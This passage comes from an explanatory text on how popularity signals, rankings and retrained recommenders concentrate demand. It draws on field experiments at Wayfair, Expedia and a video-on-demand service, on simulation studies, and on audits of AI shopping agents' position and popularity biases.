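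*Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (Korganbekova and Zuber, 2024) describes the largest test of personalised rankings, which the furniture retailer Wayfair ran from January 2020 to December 2021 with 9 million consumers. One group saw rankings based on their own browsing, and everyone in the other group saw the same bestseller list. People with personalised rankings were 10 per cent less likely to return what they bought and 2.3 per cent more likely to buy again in the same category. Products from small and niche sellers were also 15 per cent more likely to appear at the top of their pages.

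Zuber works for Wayfair. The experiment shows that a single list for everyone can match people to products less well than personalised rankings do, even at a very large retailer. It compared personalisation with a popularity ranking, so it does not measure how much better personalisation is than a ranking by average quality.

These gains depend on tracking shoppers. Korganbekova and Zuber retrained Wayfair's algorithm as if browsers deleted browsing history after seven days of inactivity, and its predictions became nearly 50 per cent less accurate. In their model of shoppers' behaviour, this lowered the average benefit to a consumer from $25 to $20 and cut small sellers' revenue by 5.6 per cent. A retailer that wants to serve different tastes therefore has a reason to collect data that its customers may prefer to keep private.

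### Sharing demand among near-equals

Dividing buyers by taste still leaves one winner in each group. Suppose two songs have qualities of 0.8 and 0.795 and everyone has the same tastes. Moving from an even split of trials to a monopoly for the better song raises purchases per visitor from 0.7975 to 0.8, a gain of 0.3 per cent, while the other musician's share falls from about half to almost nothing.

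Berbeglia and Van Hentenryck (2017), in *Taming the Matthew Effect in Online Markets with Social Influence*, propose using randomness to spread demand across more songs. The platform runs several parallel worlds and assigns each visitor to one at random. In each world, it adds random noise to the estimated qualities before ranking the songs, then keeps that order fixed. It also keeps separate counts for each world. Different songs win because different songs get the top slot in each world.

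The policy works only if the top slot is enough to make a slightly worse song win. For the best three songs, with qualities q₁ ≥ q₂ ≥ q₃, Berbeglia and Van Hentenryck assume that

v₁q₃ > v₂q₁

so even the third-best song has the highest w when it is on top. In the original 50-song list this fails, since the best song still wins from the second slot. The researchers therefore changed the qualities of the best three songs to 0.8, 0.795 and 0.79 for their main simulations.

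The long-run cost is easy to calculate. If Pᵢ is the chance that song i gets the top slot, the fraction of purchases lost compared with the quality ranking is

[P₂(q₁ − q₂) + P₃(q₁ − q₃)] / q₁

If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and only the best three songs compete for the top slot, they win it in about 35, 33 and 31 per cent of worlds, and the loss is about 0.6 per cent. The loss would be zero if the three songs were equally good. As their qualities move apart, it rises at first because a weaker song still wins in some worlds.

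In simulations with ten worlds and 2 million visitors, the policy reduced inequality among the three songs from about 1 under the quality ranking to about 0.45, on a measure that runs from 0 to 1.41. The initial loss of sales was larger than the formula predicts because each world had only a tenth of the visitors, so the counts took longer to become informative.

Ten worlds are too few to guarantee each song a fair share. The number of worlds that a song wins has a standard deviation of about 1.5, or 15 per cent of the market. In about one case in 20, at least one of the three songs would not get the top slot in any of the ten. More worlds would even out the shares but make each market slower. Unlike segmentation by taste, this policy doesn't benefit buyers. It is meant to share income among producers, and it leaves buyers slightly worse off.

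A weaker signal would also let more than one seller keep making sales. If the site could show counts so that people responded with r = 0.5, the two-item market with B on top would settle at 0.474 purchases per visitor instead of 0.50, and A would keep 8 per cent of sales. *Popularity Signals* recommends such signals as a compromise between efficiency and inequality. It suggests displaying the square root of the number of purchases, but does not test whether people would respond to that number in proportion.

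### What purchases per visitor leaves out

If purchases per visitor were the only goal and the platform knew every item's quality, it could list only the best item and would not need the popularity signal. In the two-item market, this would give 0.50 purchases per visitor from the first day. But few people would want a music site with one song, so purchases per visitor must leave out something they value.

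The model treats every visitor as new, so it misses the value of variety to people who come back. Suppose someone visits twice and gains nothing from trying the same song again, because she either owns it or has already turned it down. She buys 0.5 songs on average if she tries B both times, but 0.8 if she tries B and then A. A list that is best for each single visit can therefore be poor over a year of visits, even if everybody agrees on which song is best. This objection is weaker for products people need only once, such as a tax program.

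The measure also counts every purchase equally. Suppose A is worth £10 more than its price to each person who buys it, and B is worth £4 more. A monopoly of A would give the average visitor a benefit of £3 (0.3 × £10), and a monopoly of B only £2 (0.5 × £4), although B sells more. Conversion can be high because an item is cheap or looks good in a short trial. Wayfair's returns show that some buyers regret a purchase, but a ranking based on purchases per trial doesn't count returns.

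Purchase counts can also understate how much buyers benefit. In Bohren and colleagues' experiment, ratings raised earnings in the markets with shared tastes, but the researchers found no evidence that more people chose a quiz over the safe payment. People gained by choosing the right quiz, so a platform that counted only purchases would have missed most of the benefit.

A musician's lost sales can hurt buyers if musicians need the income to keep working. Concentrating demand on the better of two songs gives a 0.3 per cent gain, but buyers could then miss out on the next song by the other musician. If nobody will record another song anyway, buyers lose nothing when a close second disappears, and the lost sales are a question of fairness to the musician. The trial-offer model cannot show which case applies, because its items exist from the start and cost nothing to make.

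New entrants pose a problem even if purchases per visitor is the right goal. Suppose A has had the market to itself and has built up a million purchases. B arrives, sells 300 copies in a trial period, and the platform correctly concludes that B is better and puts it on top. If B's visibility is 0.8 and A's is 0.4, only about 0.06 per cent of visitors try B, because A has so many more purchases, and purchases per visitor stay near 0.30.

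If the platform hid the counts and the two items had equal appeal, the rate would rise to 0.433 immediately. Showing the counts becomes better than hiding them only after B's stock has caught up with A's, which happens at about 32 million copies each under the growth law. A platform could avoid this wait by resetting the counts when a promising item arrives, or by counting only recent sales.

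## What carries over to recommender and ranking systems

The single-winner theorem assumes a fixed order and purchase counts that never expire, so it doesn't cover a shop that counts only recent sales. Real sites often depart from the theorem's assumptions in other ways too. For example, *The Power of Rankings* reports that a hotel's position on an online travel agent's site depends on its past clicks and purchases, on characteristics such as price, and on how well it matches the consumer. Different people therefore see different lists, and the lists change as people click and buy.

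The table matches the main parts of such a system to the trial-offer model.

| Part of the system | Counterpart in the model | Effect on the route to a single winner |
|---|---|---|
| Slots on the page | Visibility, v | Re-sorting by sales strengthens early leads. Items that never appear have v = 0 and cannot win. |
| Displayed counts | Popularity signal | Strengthen it, but a complete takeover needs influence at least proportional to purchases. |
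| Click and purchase logs | Purchase counts that visitors cannot see | Strengthen it if past volume determines exposure, and weaken it if the system corrects for exposure. |
| Retraining | Re-sorting at intervals | Strengthens it when each version learns from lists that the previous version chose. |
| Personalisation | Separate types of buyer | Weakens it, because each group can have its own winner. |
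| New items | Late arrivals with little appeal | Remove it if newcomers always get some minimum share of purchases. |
| Expiring counts | A moving window of purchases | Remove it if every item keeps some appeal of its own. |

Personalisation limits the share of purchases one item can take. In the earlier example with equal numbers of ballad and metal fans, separate rankings for each group would eventually give the ballad 53 per cent of all purchases and the metal track 47 per cent. Many systems only partly separate the groups. Collaborative filtering, a common method, finds patterns in everyone's past choices, so one group's purchases can influence what another group sees.

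New items are at a greater disadvantage in real systems than in the model. A system that relies on logged clicks and purchases may never show a product that has none. If the platform reserves a slot for new products, the slot gives each one a chance of a first sale, as appeal does in the model.

### Feedback without visible counts

A site can create feedback without showing any counts, because its logs reflect its own ranking as well as people's preferences. Suppose the site hides its counts and lists A above B, with equal appeals and the same visibilities and qualities as before. Each visitor then buys A with probability 0.200 and B with probability 0.167, so a system that ranks items by purchases per visitor will keep A on top. If the site starts with B on top, the probabilities are 0.333 for B and 0.100 for A, and the system will keep B on top. Either order produces data that seem to support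 it. More data don't help, because they only make the estimate of v × q more precise, and ranking by quality requires an estimate of q.

Item A still gets only 54.5 per cent of purchases when it is fixed in the top position. For one item to get all the purchases, the system must also cut the other items' exposure towards zero as they fall behind.

A recommender system, which selects items for each user, can do this. Suppose a site recommends one item to each visitor and picks it with probability proportional to its stock, n, in the logs. The visitor buys item i with probability qᵢ if the site recommends it, so

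P(next purchase is i) = qᵢnᵢ / Σⱼ qⱼnⱼ

This is the formula behind the single-winner theorem, with equal visibilities. B takes the whole market even though nobody sees a purchase count. If the site instead recommends items at random until the first sale, and then always recommends the item with the most purchases, the first item to sell takes the whole market. A sells first with probability 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5), or 37.5 per cent, and in that case the site never recommends B again.

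Training only on recent data does not always prevent a takeover. Suppose the site recommends items in proportion to their share of the last 100 logged purchases and gives them no other exposure. An item that drops out of those 100 purchases can never return. From any starting point, there is some chance that the next 100 purchases are all of one item, so with probability 1 a single item, not necessarily the best, eventually fills the window. In the earlier example of a chart with a moving window, B could always recover because visitors still found its title appealing.

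Dividing purchases by trials removes the advantage of volume, but a system that shows only its top-ranked item stops collecting data about the others. Suppose the site tests A and B ten times each and then always recommends the one with the higher purchase rate so far. There is a 5.5 per cent chance that B sells two copies or fewer in its test. If that happens, the site may never try B again, because A's measured rate tends towards 0.3 while B's stays at 0.2 or less. Recommending a random item to a small share of visitors would prevent this, because B would keep getting trials.

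Language models can add another feedback path. *EchoTrace* (2026) describes recommenders in which a language model also writes user profiles and other training signals. Even if the platform logs only users' choices, this generated material affects the retrained system and therefore its next recommendations.

### Clicks and bookings on a travel site

Expedia showed some users hotels in random order, which separates the effect of a hotel's position from the effect of its quality. *The Power of Rankings* analyses 166,036 hotel searches from November 2012 to June 2013, about 31 per cent of which used a random order.

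In the random lists, a hotel in the top five positions was 6.2 percentage points more likely to get a click than one below position 20. Once someone had clicked, position made almost no difference to whether they booked. The booking rate per click differed by only 0.009 percentage points between the two groups, with a standard error of 0.28. There were about 6.7 bookings per 100 clicks, so the data rule out a difference larger than roughly 8 per cent of that rate.

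This strongly supports treating visibility and quality as separate numbers. Under Expedia's usual ranking, by contrast, hotels near the top also had more bookings per click, because the site had put more suitable hotels there. An analyst who had only the logs from that ranking might have concluded that a high position makes people more willing to book.

Higher positions could attract more clicks because scrolling takes effort, or because people assume that the best hotels come first. The study separates these explanations using advertisements for unnamed hotels that Expedia placed in certain slots. Each advertisement pushes the next hotel down the page without changing its rank. People clicked on the displaced hotels less often, which supports the effort explanation.

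Expedia released only searches with at least one click and oversampled those that ended in a booking. The data are therefore good for comparing positions but don't give the site's overall booking rate.

Greminger (2022), in *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives*, used the randomly ordered searches to compare the gains in clicks and bookings. Moving an average hotel from the middle of the list to the top raised its click rate by 1.82 percentage points, or about 40 per cent of the average rate. It raised the booking rate by 0.104 points, or about 38 per cent. The two percentages should be nearly equal if position increases bookings only by increasing clicks.

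With other characteristics held at their averages, moving up one place added 0.19 percentage points to the click rate of a cheap hotel (at the tenth percentile of price) but less than 0.07 points to that of an expensive one (at the ninetieth). Hotels that people liked more also gained more. Similarly, *Examining the Impact of Ranking on Consumer Behavior and Search Engine Revenue* (Ghose, Ipeirotis and Li, 2014) combined about a million sessions from the travel site Travelocity with randomised experiments and found that a low position hurt higher-class hotels more.

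In the trial-offer model, visibility multiplies appeal, so a better slot should add more percentage points to an attractive hotel's click rate than to an unattractive one's. Larger gains for attractive hotels are therefore consistent with the model. Chen and colleagues' separate click curves for different star ratings are a better test of whether a slot has the same visibility, v, for every hotel, because they compare relative click rates.

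None of these hotel results shows a feedback loop. Expedia's random rankings did not change in response to clicks, so the experiment measures the advantage of a high position but not how that advantage would accumulate.

### Altered likes in a video store

A video-on-demand experiment came closer to the full loop, with paying customers and a list much like a bestseller chart. *Culling the Herd* (Godinho de Matos, Ferreira and colleagues, 2016) describes the experiment, which was run with a telecommunications company that rented films through its customers' televisions for $1.30 to $5.20. In July 2012, the company added a menu of the 15 films with the most likes in recent weeks, ranked by likes. Over the next 24 weeks, 22,043 subscribers rented films from that menu.

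The experiment ran in six cycles of four weeks. The first week of each cycle showed the true ranking, and the researchers chose at random which of the other weeks would contain false information. In the weeks with false information, they picked pairs of films at random and swapped their like counts, which also swapped their positions. Some swaps involved two films on the menu, and others involved one film on the menu and one from the company's general catalogue.

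Moving up one place on the menu increased a film's weekly rentals by about 4 per cent. Getting onto the menu had a much larger effect, adding about 27 rentals a week among premium subscribers, who together rented a typical catalogue film in the study only about four times a week. This fits the theory's emphasis on items that visitors never see, since a film outside the menu is much less visible than one in the lowest slot.

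An item's position and its number of likes changed together, by about 12 likes per place on average, so the experiment can't cleanly separate their effects. Moving an item up one place increased its rentals by 4.7 per cent among premium subscribers, who saw the likes, and by 1.6 per cent among standard subscribers, who saw the same order without them. The likes may explain part of this difference. But standard subscribers also had to press a button ten times to reach the menu, so those who used it may have been more willing to search.

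The researchers measured paid rentals, so the result is more relevant to sales than a study of clicks would be. However, they did not report how many people opened each film's page before renting it. A film could have gained rentals because more people looked at it or because those who looked became more willing to pay. Unlike the hotel data, the film data don't separate these two effects.

Customers partly resisted the false rankings. Films that the researchers had moved up within the menu sold 15.9 per cent less than films that had earned the same position, and got 33.1 per cent fewer new likes. Films that they had moved down within the menu sold 27.7 per cent more and got 30.1 per cent more likes than films that had earned their position. Since the company ranked films by likes, the differences in likes would tend to correct the order.

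Rentals returned to their expected trend within about four weeks of a swap. Godinho de Matos and colleagues conclude there is little evidence of lasting herding in this market. But they undid every swap at the end of the week, so the return to trend doesn't show that customers would have corrected an error that stayed in place. The differences in new likes are better evidence of correction. The menu also used only recent likes, so an early mistake would eventually have expired even if customers hadn't corrected it.

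Outside information seems to have reduced the effect of position. For the quarter of films with the most votes on the film website IMDb, moving one place had an effect 84 per cent smaller than for other films. People who already wanted to see a famous film may have looked for it wherever it was. In the model, high appeal weakens the influence of a count, but a better slot multiplies the weight of famous and obscure items equally.

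Errors can last longer when people know less about the items. Godinho de Matos and colleagues cite an experiment by Muchnik and colleagues on a social news site, in which adding a fake positive vote to comments raised their ratings by 25 per cent on average after five months. They also describe an experiment by Tucker and Zhang with listings of wedding vendors, in which displaying click counts brought popular vendors more clicks. That study did not observe purchases, so it shows that popularity attracts attention but not whether it increases sales.

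### When popularity helps good items

A platform may still want to use popularity, since it contains some information about quality. Nematzadeh and colleagues (2017) asked how much weight it should get in *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*. In their model, a user chooses by popularity with probability β and by quality otherwise. A choice by quality picks each item with probability proportional to its quality. A choice by popularity depends on the item's rank:

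P(item i) = rankᵢ^(−α) / Σⱼ rankⱼ^(−α)

The exponent α describes how strongly people concentrate on the top of the list. If α is 0, they choose at random from the whole list. If α is 3, they are eight times as likely to choose the top item as the second one.

In the simulations, item qualities were random numbers between 0 and 1, and each setting had 1,000 runs of a million choices. When no choices are based on popularity, the average quality of the chosen items is about 2/3. Choosing only by popularity gives 1/2, the same as choosing at random, because quality never influences which items get ahead. Average quality was highest at α = 1 and β of about 0.4.

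A moderate influence of popularity helps because people who choose by quality move good items up the list, where people who choose by popularity are then more likely to pick them. When α is low, people who follow popularity hardly favour the top items, so they add mostly noise. When α is high, they all follow the early leaders before choices by quality have separated good items from bad ones. The simulations with α = 2 settled early on worse items than those with α = 1.

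The exact optimum would not carry over to a shop, because the model counts a choice based on popularity as a success whatever the item's quality. In a trial-offer market, a bad item at the top attracts many trials, but few of them lead to purchases. The model therefore fits sites that measure success by clicks or views better than sites that measure it by sales.

A popularity rule that uses only an item's rank cannot send all demand to one item, because the top item gains nothing by extending its lead. If 100 items are chosen in proportion to 1/rank^α, the top item gets about 19 per cent of the popularity-based choices when α = 1 and about 83 per cent when α = 3. The same limit applies to a site that sorts by sales but hides the counts, where the lower slots always keep some visibility.

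### Retrained recommenders in simulation

Researchers can rarely study one company's recommender for years under controlled conditions, so much of the recent evidence on retraining comes from simulations. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) started from real records of Amazon purchases and of listening on the music site Last.fm, then simulated two years of use with recommenders retrained every month.

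Each simulated user followed the recommender with a fixed probability and otherwise chose without it. The recommender offered 20 items, and users who followed it picked one with probability proportional to its score. Users who chose without it also somewhat favoured popular items, so even the simulations without recommendations contained some social influence.

The SpectralCF recommender had the strongest effect, on the Amazon data. The Gini coefficient of purchases after two years was 0.71 if users ignored the recommendations and 0.95 if they always followed them. Other recommenders caused smaller increases, and the changes on Last.fm were mild. The size of the effect depends on the recommender because some also promote less popular items. One that recommends items similar to a user's past choices directed more demand to niche items than SpectralCF did.

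A Gini coefficient of 0.95 doesn't require a near-monopoly. If a fraction f of the items shares all purchases equally and the rest sell nothing, the coefficient is 1 − f. The Amazon simulation had 1,448 items, so the coefficient would be 0.95 if 72 of them shared the market equally. These items also seem to be product categories, since the examples include coffee and electrical outlets. The result therefore describes demand shifting between kinds of product and doesn't show how sales would divide between two brands of coffee.

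Concentration grew more slowly as the two years went on, and Barlacchi and colleagues suggest that it was approaching a limit. The design may partly explain this, because after the first year they trained the recommenders on only the latest 12 months of data plus the original records, which never expired. Those permanent records would act like appeal that new purchases can never completely outweigh. The theory also predicts slowing growth in a market that is still moving towards a single winner, so two years of data can't show whether concentration would stop short of that.

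In the simulations, recommendations can appear to broaden or narrow each user's consumption, depending on the comparison. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) reports that the loop broadens what each person buys while concentrating total demand. Barlacchi and colleagues also found that users who relied more on recommendations often had more varied consumption at the end. But at any fixed level of reliance, each person's consumption became less varied over time. Comparing heavy and light users of a recommender at one moment would miss this decline.

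Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, used a language model to simulate users. Each user had a profile based on a real person's Amazon history and chose one of five recommended products in each of 15 rounds. The researchers retrained the recommender on everyone's choices after every round.

The comparison covered two kinds of recommender. SASRec and Mamba4Rec score every product and recommend those with the highest scores. The generative recommenders, TIGER and OneRec, represent each product as a short sequence of codes and generate that sequence one code at a time, much as a language model generates words. OneRec is built on a language model. The table shows how unequally the recommenders distributed exposure among 11,924 toys and games. The last column gives the number of products that would produce the final Gini coefficient if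 they shared all exposure equally.

| Recommender | Gini, first round | Gini, last round | Equivalent number of products |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 0.598 | 0.907 | 1,109 |
| Mamba4Rec | 0.569 | 0.760 | 2,862 |
| TIGER | 0.933 | 0.970 | 358 |
| OneRec | 0.903 | 0.916 | 1,002 |

Exposure became more concentrated with all four recommenders. Concentration rose less with the generative ones, but it was already very high in the first round, and exposure ended up most unequal with TIGER. Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders are less prone to narrowing, but they base this mainly on other measures, such as how many product categories each user saw and how similar different users' lists became.

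In the smaller catalogue of 2,420 office products, the final Gini coefficients ranged from 0.966 to 0.993. The highest value is equivalent to about 17 products sharing all exposure equally. Every list contained five different products, so no product could have more than a fifth of the exposure, and the coefficient could not exceed 0.998. SASRec came close to that limit, yet two users' lists typically had fewer than two of their five products in common.

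TIGER's codes show concentration that product counts can miss. The first code in a sequence selects a broad group of products. In the office catalogue, the ten most common first codes accounted for 27 per cent of recommendations in the first round and 87 per cent in the last. The system could still recommend a variety of products within those groups while neglecting the rest of the catalogue. Larger versions of OneRec kept more codes in use.

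These results are more useful for comparing recommenders than for predicting what would happen on a real site. Yang and colleagues ran each setting only once and didn't check whether their simulated users behaved like real ones. The users also had to choose something from the list in every round and could not search for products. Real shoppers who search or follow outside advice would slow the feedback loop.

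Neither simulation shows one item taking nearly everything. Yang and colleagues measured what users saw, not what they chose, and a list of five products sets a low limit on any product's share of exposure. To test the single-winner theorem, a study would have to report the leading item's share of purchases over a long period and compare it across repeated runs.

*Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a review of the field, reports that about 90 per cent of studies of popularity bias include neither a live nor a simulated test. It also notes that amplifying popularity can be useful if an item became popular because it is good. It is hard to tell such an item from one that the system made popular using ordinary logs alone.

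### AI agents as buyers

When an AI agent shops for someone, the agent's responses to counts and positions replace that person's own. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in a simulated shop. Each agent saw eight products in two rows and chose one to buy. The researchers randomly varied the products' positions, badges, prices, star ratings and numbers of reviews.

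They fitted a logit model to the agents' choices that includes the logarithm of the number of reviews. The coefficient on that logarithm works like the signal exponent r, with reviews in place of purchases. All three values are below 1. The last column of the table applies the earlier formula for long-run shares to two products, one with twice the w of the other.

| Agent | Coefficient on log reviews | Effect of doubling reviews on a product's weight | Long-run share of the stronger product |
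|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.415 | 1.33 times | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.501 | 1.42 times | 80% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.739 | 1.67 times | 93% |

On these figures, a market of AI buyers would heavily favour the stronger product but not give it all the demand. The calculation assumes that reviews accumulate in proportion to purchases and that the agents respond the same way to differences much larger than those the researchers tested. The study did not simulate repeated purchases.

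Position had a large effect on all three agents. Claude Sonnet 4 would choose a product about 4.5 per cent of the time if it was in the bottom right corner, but about five times as often if it was in one of the middle columns of the top row. GPT-4.1 preferred the left-hand column, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaned towards the right. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce the effect. It also remained when the agents got a plain data list instead of a web page, so it does not come only from how they process images.

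A model update can change which product gets the most demand under a fixed ranking. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the agent's preference switched from the bottom row to the top one. On a site where many buyers used that agent, product visibility would change overnight even though the shop had not rearranged anything.

Badges could strengthen the loop. An "Overall Pick" badge would raise a product's chance of being chosen by an agent from 10 per cent to 24 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, 20 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 43 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the model, this is like multiplying the product's w by 2.9, 2.2 and 6.7 respectively. If a shop always gave the badge to its bestseller, a better product would have to overcome that advantage to take the lead, as it would under a popularity ranking.

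In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how much extra an agent would pay for a product described as popular. They showed agents two products with the same specifications and ratings, added a sentence about popularity to one, and raised its price until the agent chose it only half the time. The table gives these price premiums for headphones. Jev is a model that produces a probability for each option instead of text.

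| Claim about the product | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama-3.3-70B | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A popular choice | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Over 1,000 customers | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Bestseller, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% | 2.0% |
| Number one bestseller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 8.0% | 15.1% | 15.4% |

Weak claims had almost no effect on price, while strong ones had a large effect on some agents. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with the 10,000-customer claim in all 144 trials. A bestseller could therefore win every purchase from such an agent if its rival were otherwise identical, but would lose half of them if it cost about 13 per cent more.

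These premiums can't be converted into a signal exponent. The wording became stronger as the number of customers rose, so the change between 1,000 and 10,000 customers may be due to the word "best-selling". The other product made no claim at all, so we can learn little about how an agent would compare 10,000 customers with 5,000. A low premium can also mean that an agent is very sensitive to price. Claude Sonnet almost never paid 10 per cent more for an identical product, which may partly explain its low premiums.

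The agents also tended to choose whichever product came first. GPT-4o did so in 56 per cent of trials overall and in about 65 per cent when little else separated the products. For agents that were sensitive to price, a discount of 3.2 per cent or less on another product could offset the advantage of the first position. For Amazon's Nova Micro, which hardly responded to price, the discount would have to be more than 80 per cent. The audit appeared in October 2026 but tested mainly older models, and newer ones may respond differently.

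Neither study let one agent's purchase change the counts that the next agent saw. In Chupilkin's experiment with AI readers, earlier selections did change the counts that later readers saw. Selections became more concentrated, but no single paper dominated. The Gini coefficient averaged 0.844 in the worlds with counts, about the same as if 18 of the 114 papers had shared all the selections equally.
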